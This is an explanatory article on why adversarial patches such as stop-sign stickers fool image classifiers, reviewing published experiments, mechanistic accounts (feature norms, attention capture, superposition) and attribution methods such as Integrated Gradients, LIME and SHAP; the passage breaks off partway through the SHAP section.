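# Why it is hard to explain how a small patch makes a neural network misread a stop sign

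## The stop-sign experiment and what an explanation of it would have to say

An adversarial patch is a small, visible region of an image whose pixels have been chosen by numerical optimisation to make a neural network give a wrong answer. Research on adversarial examples began with changes spread over a whole image that were too faint for people to see. A patch can be seen, and it can be printed and stuck on a real object. The standard example is a stop sign that a network labels as a speed-limit sign. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists this example among the well-known failures of machine vision. It uses the term "evasion attack" for any attack that changes the input to a trained network without interfering with its training.

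Showing that a patch works is easy, but explaining why it works is much harder, partly because "why" can refer to several questions. The original experiment helps to separate these questions because its design settles one of them.

### The experiment

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) stuck black and white shapes on a real stop sign and photographed it in a lab. A network trained on road signs labelled every photograph as Speed Limit 45. The same team's preprint, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017), describes the set-up and gives the measurements for each position.

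The network was a classifier, which gives an image a score for each class in a fixed list. The team found no public classifier for US road signs, so they trained their own, LISA-CNN, on a collection of US sign photographs called LISA. CNN stands for convolutional neural network, the usual design for images, which slides small filters across the picture. The team kept the 17 sign types with the most examples, out of 47, used at most 500 training images of each, and resized every image to 32 by 32 pixels. The resulting training set had 4,083 images, including 500 stop signs and 114 Speed Limit 45 signs. LISA-CNN has three convolutional layers and a final layer that combines their output. It labelled 91% of its test images correctly.

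The team's second target was a public network design that they trained on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. They had no German stop sign to put stickers on, so they replaced the German stop signs in the data with American ones. This network, GTSRB-CNN, correctly classified 95.7% of its test images and 99.4% of the team's own 181 stop-sign photographs.

Each attack was targeted, meaning that the team chose the wrong class in advance, Speed Limit 45 for LISA-CNN and Speed Limit 80 for GTSRB-CNN. One set of stickers imitated graffiti and spelled LOVE and HATE. The other, which the team called abstract art, consisted of black and white shapes. The team searched for weak areas of the sign before placing them. The team also printed a full-size poster that looked like a faded stop sign and laid it over the real one.

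In the lab, the researchers photographed the sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off to one side. For the drive-by test, they fixed a smartphone to a car, started filming about 250 feet from the sign, drove towards it at no more than 20 miles per hour and kept every tenth frame.

| Classifier | Alteration | Chosen wrong class | Lab photographs | Drive-by frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
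| LISA-CNN | art stickers | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 28 of 33 (84.8%) |
| LISA-CNN | graffiti stickers | Speed Limit 45 | 10 of 15 (66.67%) | no test |
| LISA-CNN | faded poster | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |
| GTSRB-CNN | art stickers | Speed Limit 80 | 12 of 15 (80%) | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |

A photograph counted as a successful attack only if the classifier had correctly labelled the clean sign from the same distance and angle. LISA-CNN labelled every clean sign correctly, both in the lab and from the car. The samples are small, but *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) reproduced the main result with the same LISA-CNN and a new implementation of the art stickers. The network again labelled every clean sign correctly. It misclassified every photograph of a sign with stickers, and in 95.56% of them it gave the wrong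 label the attack was designed to produce.

The networks in the experiment were small research classifiers, and the team cropped each photograph to the sign by hand. A car needs a detector, which finds the sign in the frame and then labels it. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two common detectors on the original team's pictures and videos, and both found the altered stop signs about as well as the real ones. According to UC San Diego, the original team acknowledged in a public FAQ that real self-driving cars might not be vulnerable to this attack. Tests on production cars have since given different results from the 2018 ones. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found no effect in 28 of 30 combinations, though their attacks were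 meant to hide a sign, not to change its label. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about traffic, but it is a nearly ideal case for explanation because the networks are small and the conditions are on record.

### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A 32-by-32 colour image has 1,024 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers. The first layer multiplies these numbers by weights set during training, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The next layer does the same with the results. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called the class's logit. LISA-CNN produces 17 logits, and its answer is the class with the largest one.

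Most classifiers then turn the logits into probabilities. With y(c) for the logit of class c, the usual formula is

p(c) = exp(y(c)) / (sum of exp(y(k)) over all classes k)

In the usual softmax formula, the ratio between two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so the probabilities show how close two classes were. With the art stickers on the sign, photographed from 5 feet at 15 degrees, LISA-CNN gave 0.39 to Speed Limit 45 and 0.30 to Stop. If the network used softmax, the wrong class led by about 0.26 in logits. From 15 feet, head on, the probabilities were 0.79 and 0.05, a lead of about 2.8. Both photographs count equally towards the 100% success rate, but a small change in the logits would have made Stop the top class again in the first.

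The other recurring quantity is the gradient, which measures how fast an output changes when an input value changes slightly. Suppose the gradient of the Speed Limit 45 logit at one pixel value is 2. Raising that value by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.02. For each image, each class has 3,072 gradients, one per input number, and a computer can calculate them all in a single backward pass. Attackers use gradients to design patches, and many explanation methods use them to estimate which pixels mattered. But gradients describe the effect of tiny changes, so they may not predict the effect of a large one, such as a sticker turning a red pixel black.

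Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, write the patched image in a form that suits the stop sign too:

patched image = x(1 − m) + zm

Here x is the clean image and z holds the patch. The mask m is an array the size of the image, with a 1 at every pixel the patch covers and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the formula returns z inside the patch and x everywhere else. The attacker picks a target class and looks for a z that makes the classifier output that class.

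The two terms of the formula represent the two effects of a sticker. It removes the original pixels, perhaps part of a letter, and adds new ones. Either effect could be the reason the network's answer changes.

### Four questions in one

Someone who asks why LISA-CNN classified the patched stop sign as Speed Limit 45 may want to know which part of the image caused the error, how the network represented the patch internally, which internal steps changed the output, or why training left the network vulnerable to such a patch. A good answer to one of these questions can be useless as an answer to another.

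**Where the cause lies.** The experiment's design places the cause of the error in the altered part of the sign. Subramanya and colleagues give the general argument: if the attacker can alter only the pixels inside the patch, the cause of the wrong answer must be inside the patch. The comparison is slightly looser with a physical sign, because the clean and altered signs appear in separate photographs and the experiment did not control the lighting. But the network labeled the clean sign correctly from every position, so another cause is unlikely. How precisely the argument locates the cause depends on the size of the mask. The faded poster covers the whole sign, so in that case the argument shows only that the cause is somewhere on the sign.

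Even for the stickers, the answer does not isolate the effect of any one sticker, or show whether they work by covering part of the sign or by adding something new to it. Stickers of the same shape in the sign's own red would help separate these two effects, because they would hide the same letters while adding very little.

An investigator after an accident would have the patched frame and the wrong label, but not the clean image x or the mask m. Visible stickers would not prove an attack, because real stop signs often carry graffiti, which is why the team chose that disguise. LISA-CNN also mislabels about 9% of its ordinary test images, so the cause might be glare, a bad crop or an odd angle. Attribution methods produce heatmaps, which are meant to show how much each part of an image contributed to the answer. They are an attempt to get "where" from the single frame and the network alone.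 Researchers in the laboratory can check a heatmap against the known mask, but the investigator would have no mask to check it against.

Several explanations fit the network's misreading of the stop sign as Speed Limit 45. The stickers may have set off the same internal responses as the strokes of a 4 and a 5. They may have hidden enough of the word STOP that another class scored highest without any added evidence for it. Or they may have produced a combination of responses that means nothing to a person but raises the score for Speed Limit 45. Knowing where the stickers are does not help us choose among these explanations.

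The second-ranked labels in the tables of Evtimov and colleagues hint at how the stickers worked. On GTSRB-CNN, the German network, the runner-up to Speed Limit 80 was another speed limit, 70 or 100, in nine of the twelve successful lab photographs. On LISA-CNN, the American network, the runner-up to Speed Limit 45 was Stop in 13 of 15 photographs with the art stickers, and never another speed limit, although the list of classes includes limits of 25, 30 and 35. The stickers seem to have pushed the sign towards speed limits in general on the German network. On the American one, they seem to have raised the score of one speed limit while the Stop score remained relatively high. If so, the same kind of sticker worked differently on the two networks, and a single explanation of how stickers fool classifiers would be wrong for at least one of them. But labels are outputs, and confirming this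 would require examining the networks' intermediate layers.

An explanation has to identify the steps by which the patch changed the network's answer. Anyone who has LISA-CNN's weights can run the clean and patched images through it and print every intermediate number. But the printout would explain nothing to a person, since a patch can change many of those numbers at once and most of the changes may not matter. An explanation has to pick out the few that do. We can check the choice by setting those values back to what they were for the clean sign, leaving everything else as the patch made it, and seeing whether the answer returns to Stop.

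Lu and colleagues point out that if a classifier does well on ordinary test images, the images it gets wrong must be rare among those it normally receives. Yet an optimiser can find one close to almost any starting image. The stop-sign result adds a second puzzle, because the same stickers kept working as the distance and angle changed. The network's errors were consistent across views, much as its correct answers are, although nobody had trained it to make consistent errors.

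Lu and colleagues considered two explanations. Training on many views of each sign might have made the errors as stable as the correct labels. They preferred a simpler explanation, that close cropping by hand had removed most of the variation in distance and slant that could have weakened the stickers' effect. The sticker team later tried cropping at random, keeping most of the sign in the picture. The art stickers then produced the chosen class about 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, and some wrong class 90% and 100% of the time, respectively. Careful cropping had clearly helped the attack but did not fully explain its success. However, even a loose crop fits the sign roughly to the frame and so hides much of the change in distance, so the question remains partly open.

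The small training set does not seem to explain the error, because the same method also worked on Inception-v3, a standard classifier of everyday objects trained on a far larger collection. A sticker on a microwave oven made Inception-v3 classify it as a phone in 90% of the photographs.

### Predicting the next patch

It is easy to answer each of these questions with something that sounds right but predicts nothing. Evtimov and colleagues give two such answers. They suggest that the graffiti stickers did worse possibly because of mismatches in the regions covered. When they altered a Right Turn sign so that the network would read it as Stop, it read the sign as Added Lane in three of the four failures, which they attribute to warning signs looking alike. Both guesses are sensible, but they were made after the results were known and would have been different if the results had been.

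A stricter requirement is that someone should be able to use the explanation to predict what an untried patch will do. For example, they should be able to predict what happens if the stickers move two inches to the left or one of them falls off, and which other misclassifications a patch could cause.

*Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) reports experiments that also used LISA-CNN, with stop signs and other signs from Street View images. A single plain black or white sticker in a well-chosen place was enough to cause a wrong label, sometimes with 90% confidence. The theory that the 2018 stickers worked by imitating a "45" gives no reason to expect this, because a plain sticker contains no picture of a digit. A theory based on position and coverage might. The result does not refute the imitation theory for the 2018 stickers, since those had to produce one chosen class, which is harder than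 producing any wrong class.

The 2018 data provide a similar test, which nobody seems to have passed. The graffiti stickers worked at all seven positions beyond 10 feet but failed at five of the eight nearer ones, where LISA-CNN classified the sign as Stop four times and Yield once. Someone who understood what the stickers did inside the network should be able to derive this pattern from the weights without first looking at the table.

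## How a small patch changes the network's answer

An attacker can make a patch without understanding what it will do inside the network, because the gradient shows how to change each pixel to make the chosen wrong class slightly more probable. Brown, Mané and colleagues used gradients in *Adversarial Patch* (2017) to make universal patches, which work on many images, including ones the attacker has never seen.

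### How an attacker makes a patch

The attacker picks a target class, such as toaster, and starts with arbitrary pixels. A program pastes the patch into a photograph at a random position, size and angle, runs the classifier, and calculates how the log-probability of "toaster" would change with each pixel value in the patch. It shifts every value slightly in the direction that helps, then does the same with another photograph and another placement. The program is searching for the patch p that maximises

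average of log Pr(toaster | A(p, x, l, t))

Here x is a photograph, l is a location, t is a rotation and change of size, and A is the operation that pastes the patch in. Because the photographs keep changing and the program can adjust only the patch, the program ends up with a patch that changes the network's answer on almost any background.

When another class has a much higher logit than all the rest, the target's log-probability is almost exactly the target's logit minus that class's logit. The search can therefore increase the target's log-probability by raising the target's logit, lowering the other class's logit, or both.

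Brown and colleagues trained one patch on five standard networks that classify everyday objects. They printed it and put it on a table next to a banana. VGG16, one of the five networks, labelled the scene a banana with 97% confidence before the patch was added and a toaster with 99% confidence afterwards. As a control, the team pasted pictures of a real toaster into photographs, and these were much less effective than the patch. Patches trained on four of the networks also worked on the fifth. But a patch has to be fairly large to work on any scene and on an unfamiliar network. Brown and colleagues note that changing a single pixel in a 32-by-32 image is often enough if the attacker knows the image and the network and will accept any wrong class.

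"Adversarial Patch" suggests that the patch works because of how classification tasks are set up. A photograph may show several objects but has only one correct label, so a network has to learn to pick out the most prominent, or "salient", object. On this view, the patch outweighs the rest of the scene because it is far more salient than any real object. The toaster control fits this view. But the team did not look inside the networks, and if the only evidence that the patch is salient is that it determined the label, calling it salient does not explain why it did. An explanation would have to identify which quantity inside the network is larger for the patch than for the banana.

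### From the first layer to the final sum

Suppose every filter in a convolutional network covers 3 by 3 positions. Each value in the first layer's output then depends on a 3 by 3 block of pixels, called its receptive field, and the patch can change the value only if it overlaps that block. The receptive field is 5 by 5 pixels in the second layer, 7 by 7 in the third, and so on. Many networks also shrink the grid of values between layers, which makes the receptive field grow faster. In the last layers of a deep network, it can cover most of the image, so in principle a patch in one corner can affect the values for the opposite corner.

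In practice most of the effect stays near the patch. A pixel in the middle of the window that feeds a value has many more routes to it through the layers than a pixel at the edge. *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) relies on an earlier result that the influence of pixels falls off from the centre like a bell curve. The width of the curve grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the width of the window grows in proportion to the number of layers, so four times as many layers make the window about four times as wide but the curve only twice as wide.

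At the end of the convolutional layers, each position on the map has a list of numbers, called a feature vector. Many classifiers average these vectors over all positions and then compare the average with a set of weights for each class:

y(c) = (average over positions of f · w(c)) + b(c)

Here y(c) is again the logit for class c, f is the feature vector at one position, w(c) holds the weights for that class, and b(c) is a constant. The dot means the network multiplies f and w(c) number by number and adds the products. Every position counts equally in the average, including the few under the patch.

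### An invented patch with 100 pixels

Because the network's answer comes from a sum, a patch can change it without any one part of the patch mattering much. In an illustration with invented numbers, the logit for Stop on a clean sign is 6 higher than the logit for Speed Limit 45. The patch has 100 pixels, and each can move this difference by 0.075 in either direction, depending on its colour. The effects add up, so if every pixel's colour moves the difference towards Speed Limit 45, the total change is 7.5, which is enough to put Speed Limit 45 ahead.

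An optimiser gives every pixel in the patch the colour that favours Speed Limit 45. The total shift is 100 × 0.075 = 7.5 logits, which puts Speed Limit 45 ahead by 1.5 logits and changes the network's answer.

In a random patch, each pixel is as likely to favour one class as the other, so most of the effects cancel. The typical size of the sum is √100 × 0.075 = 0.75 logits, a tenth of the optimised shift, which leaves Stop ahead by more than 5 logits. For a random patch to change the answer, at least 91 of the 100 pixels would have to favour Speed Limit 45. The chance of that is less than two in a billion billion, so years of testing this network with random patches could miss the failure.

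Each of the 100 pixels in the optimised patch accounts for 1% of the shift. Removing the effect of any single pixel leaves 7.425 logits, which is still enough to cause the error. Bringing back the answer Stop takes the removal of 21 pixels, and any 21 are enough, so an investigator looking for the pixels that caused the error would find no short list. The pixels all push the same way, but so do those of every other patch that flips this network's answer by the same margin, and only the full list of 100 colours distinguishes this patch from the others.

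The invented patch shows only that a short explanation need not exist. In a real network, the effect of one pixel depends on its neighbours, and some parts of a patch may matter far more than others. In a later test, single plain stickers fooled LISA-CNN. They had no fine pattern for an optimiser to align, so a short explanation based on their position might be enough.

Optimised patches do much more damage than random ones. Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026), in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, tested a network that finds photographs of the same pedestrian taken by different cameras. Its retrieval score was 90% with no patch, 75% with a random patch and 0.4% with an optimised one. On another network, which the patch generator had not trained against, the corresponding scores were 72%, 68% and 0.4%. Random patches did some damage,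 perhaps because they covered part of the person, but most of the loss came from the choice of pixels.

### Large activations under the patch

Yu and colleagues propose that the unspecified quantity behind "salience" is the norm (length) of the feature vectors under the patch. Since the network averages over all positions, a patch that strongly affects only a few of them has to change the vectors there by a lot to change the network's answer.

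Their calculation assumes that the clean vectors all point exactly towards the true class, and that the changes made by the patch all point in the best direction for moving the score from the true class to the target. The network's answer then changes to the target if √2 times the total length of the changes exceeds the total length of the clean vectors. If the changes fell evenly on a tenth of the positions, each would have to be about seven times as long as the average clean vector. A real patch has some effect over a wider area, so the changes can be shorter than this. For ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the team calculated that the largest change should be at least 2.2 times the average clean length. In tests with patches covering 5% of the image, this held for 99.2% of the images.

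The effect grows as it passes through the network. At the ends of ResNet-50's four main stages, the change under the patch averaged 1.05, 1.80, 2.98 and 3.39 times the typical clean length.

The team then added a step to the network that shortens any feature vector longer than 1.1 times the average on its map, and optimised new patches against the altered network. Without the step, patches cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 0.3%. With it, accuracy was 73.3% on clean images and 59.6% on patched ones. Limiting the vectors' length removed most of the patches' effect, which is much better evidence than a picture of large activations that long vectors cause the errors.

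Shortening the vectors may help partly for reasons other than the one the team derived. It also weakens the gradients that the attacker follows, so part of the gain may come from the attacker finding weaker patches. Shortening also worked fairly well against patches made for a single image, where accuracy under attack was 50.6%. The team's calculation does not cover that case, because it assumes that the patch's effect hardly depends on the image, and they say the result needs further investigation.

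Two other papers are consistent with this explanation. *PatchGuard* (2020) describes a defence for networks with small receptive fields. The defence relies on the assumption that an attacker who can reach only a few positions must create abnormally high values there. Claudel and colleagues mapped the squared length of the feature vector at each position (the sum of its squared activations). The patch dominated the map in their example images, but they report no measurements across a larger set.

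The norm account answers one of the four "why" questions, how the network represents the patch, and partly answers another, which internal steps change the output. It explains how patches in general can change the network's answer, since a long vector gives the patch a large share of the average. It doesn't explain why the answer is toaster rather than black swan, which depends on the vector's direction. With a slightly stricter limit on length, accuracy under attack was between 55.7% and 63.3% for all four target classes the team tried. Their networks included Inception-v3, which the stop-sign team had also fooled, but they did not include LISA-CNN.

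### Attention drawn to the patch

Vision transformers combine distant parts of an image in a different way. They cut the image into squares and turn each one into a list of numbers called a token. From every token, the network calculates a query, a key and a value, each of them another list of numbers. It compares a token's query with the keys of all the tokens, and the better the match, the more weight it gives to the corresponding value:

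output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for the whole image, and d is the length of a key. The softmax turns each query's matches into weights that add up to one, just as it turns logits into probabilities. This calculation is called attention. Unlike a convolutional filter, it can carry the effect of a patch across the whole image in a single layer.

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) found in *Give Me Your Attention* that in trained transformers, the queries often lie close together in one group and the keys in another. An attacker can design a patch whose key lies closer to the queries, which can improve its match with nearly all of them at once. The other tokens then take most of their new content from the patch instead of the rest of the image.

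Ordinary patches mostly do not work this way. The softmax is often nearly flat, so small changes to the matches barely alter the weights. The gradient through the weights was typically about a twentieth of the gradient through the values. An optimiser following the gradient therefore mainly changes the patch token's value and has little effect on the token's weight. To get round this, Lovisotto and colleagues added a term to the attacker's objective that directly rewards a better match between the patch's key and the queries.

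The term helped, but ordinary patches were already very effective. On 1,000 photographs, the transformer ViT-B was right 85.0% of the time. The better of two ordinary attacks cut this to 3.1% with a patch covering 0.5% of the image, and adding the term cut it to 0.1%. On a higher-resolution version, with a patch covering 0.17% of the image, accuracy was 13.2% under the better ordinary attack and 1.9% with the term added.

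The team's most informative test used DETR, a detector that passes the output of a convolutional network to a transformer. They put the patch near the top left corner and aimed to make DETR miss objects elsewhere. Then they replaced a single key, the one the attention term had targeted, with the key from the same position in the clean image. These are the detection scores for one of the four versions of DETR, on a scale where the clean images score 54.25:

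| Objective used to make the patch | Score with the patch | Score after restoring one key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ordinary | 17.67 | 17.51 |
| ordinary plus attention term | 7.34 | 52.92 |
| attention term only | 15.03 | 53.48 |

For patches made with the attention term, restoring one key out of at least 2,500 undid nearly all the damage. For the ordinary patch, doing so recovered nothing on one version and only about 1 to 4 points on the other three. So two patches with the same size, position and aim damaged the output through different internal steps. An explanation based on attention would be right for only one of them, and nobody could tell which from the missed objects alone.

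The DETR results also go against a prediction by Brown and colleagues, who expected a toaster patch not to affect a detector's results for the rest of the image. Even when Lovisotto and colleagues excluded objects that mostly overlapped with the patch, the scores still fell sharply. However, their patches were made to suppress detections, so the prediction may still hold for a patch designed only to look like a toaster.

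Attention capture explains well which internal steps changed the output, and anyone with the clean image can test the explanation on a particular patch by restoring the key and checking the result. In the first layer of ViT-B, the combined query and key weights could stretch a vector by a factor of at most 0.8 before training and 61 after. The larger the factor, the more a small change to the patch can move its key. The team did not establish why training increases the factor so much.

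The account cannot explain the stop-sign result, because LISA-CNN is a convolutional network without attention layers. It is also less convincing for attacks that aim for a chosen wrong class. When Lovisotto and colleagues ran such attacks on image classifiers, the added term did not consistently improve the results. They suggest that the two parts of the objective may need different weights for these attacks.

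### Predictive patterns that people do not perceive

Large norms and captured attention describe the patch's effects inside the network. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed an explanation that starts with the training data. Photographs contain patterns that go with the correct label but that people do not notice. Researchers call these patterns non-robust features because slight changes to the pixels can destroy or imitate them. Training pushes a network to use anything that predicts the label, so the network comes to depend on these features. In this explanation, an attack succeeds by adding a feature that normally goes with another class.

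*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) lists the main experiment of Ilyas and colleagues among the facts that a theory of adversarial examples should explain. For example, a researcher might alter a photograph of a dog until a network classifies it as a cat, label the altered photograph "cat", and build a training set from many such examples. The labels look wrong to a person, but a new network trained on this set classifies ordinary photographs correctly. It seems to have learned what cats look like from the alterations, so the alterations must have something in common with real photographs of cats.

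This explanation addresses why training leaves a network vulnerable to attacks in general. Applied to LISA-CNN, it suggests that the training images of Speed Limit 45 signs shared some pattern that the stickers reproduced. It does not identify the pattern, so it does not help predict whether the stickers would still work if they were moved two inches to the left.

The evidence also concerns faint changes to whole images rather than patches. A similar experiment with patches would need a different patch for every image, because otherwise the new network could learn to recognise only the patch.

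### Interference between features

The remaining account starts from a shortage of space. An internal feature is a pattern that a neuron, or a direction across many neurons, responds to. Networks can store more features than they have neurons, an arrangement called superposition. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so a reading of one feature picks up a little of the others:

reading of feature j = a(j) + sum over other features i of (a(i) × overlap of i and j)

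where a(i) is how strongly feature i is active. On ordinary images most features are inactive, and the sum stays small. An attacker can activate many features slightly, choosing ones whose overlaps all push the reading the same way. The arithmetic is that of the invented patch, with features in place of pixels.

Elhage and colleagues reported in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small artificial networks became more vulnerable to attack as they packed in more features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks this explains.

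Gorton and Lewis tested cause and effect in both directions. Their artificial networks had to pass 100 features through 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer in the data, the networks packed in more of them and, apart from one dip, became easier to attack. When they trained the networks on attacked examples, which makes a network more robust, the networks packed in fewer. In one pair of networks they examined closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

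They could run only half of this test on a real image classifier, ResNet18, because no one knows how to adjust superposition directly in such a network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a layer's activity into separate features. It reconstructed the activity of robust networks more accurately than that of ordinary ones, which they took as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the ordinary network, a strong attack also raised the number of active features from about 126 to 351. Both findings fit the theory but are indirect. Robust networks may simply have less detail to reconstruct, and the autoencoder may show extra features whenever the activity is unlike anything it was trained on.

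Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived which attack should work best from the directions in the network. In a linear network, the best change to the input for moving the answer from class j to class k is proportional to

Wᵀ (w(k) − w(j))

where W holds the weights that compress the input and w(j) and w(k) are the directions for the two classes. Attacks found by an optimiser matched this formula closely, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. That is less impressive than it sounds, because in a linear network the formula is just the gradient of the difference between the two logits, which the optimiser more or less follows anyway.

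When the team gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it had room to keep the class directions at right angles, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Each input value in this artificial task was evidence for only one class, so the data contained none of the misleading patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe. Superposition can therefore make a network vulnerable even without such patterns.

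Non-robust features may still matter in photographs, where both causes could operate. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition can also explain the experiment with wrong labels, because the alterations contain interfering combinations of features that are useful on real images. Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as a sufficient cause but not a necessary one. They discuss how it compares with older theories, but their experiments do not test the theories against each other.

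The team also tested vision transformers trained on small photographs in ten classes. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the true one and the target. In one attack that made a network mistake a truck for a car, the altered pixels also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship. When the team limited the last layer to two dimensions, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.89, but the network classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Without a deliberate limit, the correlation was 0.14 under a light penalty on large weights and 0.79 under a heavy one, which left the network using only about six dimensions.

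Superposition is mainly an explanation of why training leaves networks vulnerable. Packing features together lets a network represent more with the same number of neurons, but it also makes the features interfere with one another. The theory also partly describes how a network represents an attacked image, and its predictions about other classes relate it more closely to particular attacks than the theory of non-robust features. But Gorton and Lewis, like Stevinson and colleagues, tested small changes spread over the input. A patch makes large changes in one place, and evidence from one kind of attack may not apply to the other. Work on patches at the level of features has begun with *Detect and Suppress* (2026), which is about defending models that control robots.

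The stop-sign data can help test the interference account on real stickers. With the art stickers, the second-ranked label was usually another speed limit on the German network but never on LISA-CNN. If overlap between class directions caused this, the speed-limit directions should lie close together in the German network's last layer, while in LISA-CNN's last layer the direction for 45 should lie well away from those for 25, 30 and 35. LISA-CNN has only 17 classes, so it may have had room to keep them all apart. Anyone with both networks' weights could check these predictions without running any images.

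## How attribution methods compute a heatmap

An attribution method takes one output of the network and gives each part of the image a number for its contribution to that output. Software then turns the numbers into colours and lays them over the picture as a heatmap. This requires only the patched frame and a working copy of the network, whereas restoring a key, as Lovisotto and colleagues did, also requires a clean image to copy the key from.

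The user must first choose which output to explain. For the patched stop sign, this could be the logit for Speed Limit 45, the logit for Stop, or the probability of either, and each choice can give a different heatmap. In the formulas below, F is the chosen output, x is the image, and x(i) is one of the numbers in the image. Each pixel has three numbers, so the user must also decide how to combine their three attributions into one, for example by adding them.

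### Plain gradients

The oldest of these methods for deep networks uses the gradient itself:

attribution of i = |∂F/∂x(i)|

Computing the gradient of the output with respect to every pixel takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. Some users keep the gradient's sign to separate pixels that would raise the output if brightened from pixels that would lower it. Others multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, which estimates how much the output would fall if the pixel were set to zero. This estimate would be exact for a linear network, but real networks are not linear.

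Gradient maps tend to look speckled because neighbouring pixels can have very different gradients. A variant called SmoothGrad makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and averages the resulting maps. The user chooses how much noise to add and how many copies to make.

A more serious problem is saturation, where an output rises and then levels off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example F = 1 − exp(−5x). Raising x from 0 to 1 raises F from 0 to 0.993, and x is responsible for the whole rise. But the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034, so a gradient map would show x as nearly irrelevant. Patches are likely to cause this problem because an optimiser keeps raising the target's score for as long as it can.

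### Integrated Gradients and the baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by measuring the gradient at many points and not only at the final image. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a reference image called the baseline, x′, and moves in a straight line to the real image:

attribution of i = (x(i) − x′(i)) × average of ∂F/∂x(i) over the images x′ + α(x − x′), as α goes from 0 to 1

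With a black baseline, the images along the path show the same photograph getting brighter. The computer calculates the gradient at each step and averages the results. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the exact value, so the method takes 20 to 300 times as much computation as a plain gradient.

Integrated Gradients has a property called completeness:

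sum of all attributions = F(x) − F(x′)

On each small step along the path, the change in F is the sum, over all pixels, of the pixel's gradient times the pixel's change. Adding up the steps gives the total change in F. Integrated Gradients groups the same terms by pixel, so its attributions have the same sum. If a user finds that the attributions do not add up to the difference in output, the calculation needs more steps.

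Completeness fixes the total but not how it is divided among the pixels. A curved path from the same baseline to the same image gives the same total but may divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight path because it always treats interchangeable pixels alike, and claimed that no other path does. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the 2017 uniqueness claims. Their paper gives four new sets of conditions, each of which singles out Integrated Gradients within a class of methods.

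The choice of baseline matters more in practice. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an image that contains no signal and gives a score near zero, and they use black for object recognition. Black would be a poor choice for the stop sign because the formula multiplies each pixel's average gradient by x(i) − x′(i), which is zero wherever the image is also black. Black stickers would therefore get almost no attribution, whatever their effect on the network. A white baseline would hide white stickers in the same way.

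A researcher with the clean image could use it as the baseline. If the attacker pasted the patch in digitally, the two images are identical outside the patch, so every pixel there gets an attribution of zero. The attributions of the pixels under the patch add up to the whole change in the logit. The heatmap would pick out the patch perfectly, but only because the choice of baseline already specified where the patch was.

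### Covering parts of the image

Occlusion avoids gradients altogether. The user covers a region R of the image, runs the network again and records the change:

attribution of R = F(x) − F(x with R covered)

Sliding the cover across the image produces a heatmap. Subramanya and colleagues describe a version that uses an 11-by-11-pixel square. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, the square has about 400 positions if it moves 11 pixels at a time and almost 46,000 if it moves one pixel at a time. Each position requires a forward pass. The user chooses the size of the square, the distance between positions and what fills the square.

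A cover placed on a stop sign is in effect a plain sticker, and a single plain sticker can be enough to fool LISA-CNN. If the Stop score falls when a grey square covers the letter O, the network may have been using the O, or the square may have acted as an attack.

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, covers many regions at once. The user divides the image into regions and makes many copies, each with a random selection of regions covered. The network scores all the copies. A program then fits a simple linear model that predicts the score from the list of visible regions, by choosing the numbers φ that minimise

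sum over copies z of π(z) × (F(z) − φ(0) − sum of φ(i)z(i))² + penalty

Here z(i) is 1 if region i is visible in the copy and 0 if it is covered. F(z) is the network's output for that copy, and π(z) gives more weight to copies closer to the original. The penalty favours models that use few regions. The fitted φ(i) is the attribution of region i. The user chooses the regions, the cover, the number of copies, the weights and the penalty.

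SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, divides the output by a rule from game theory for sharing what a group of players has earned together. Start with every region covered and uncover them one at a time, in some order. When region i appears, F changes by some amount. The Shapley value of region i is the average of that change over all possible orders:

φ(i) = average over orders of [F(earlier regions and i visible) − F(earlier regions visible)]

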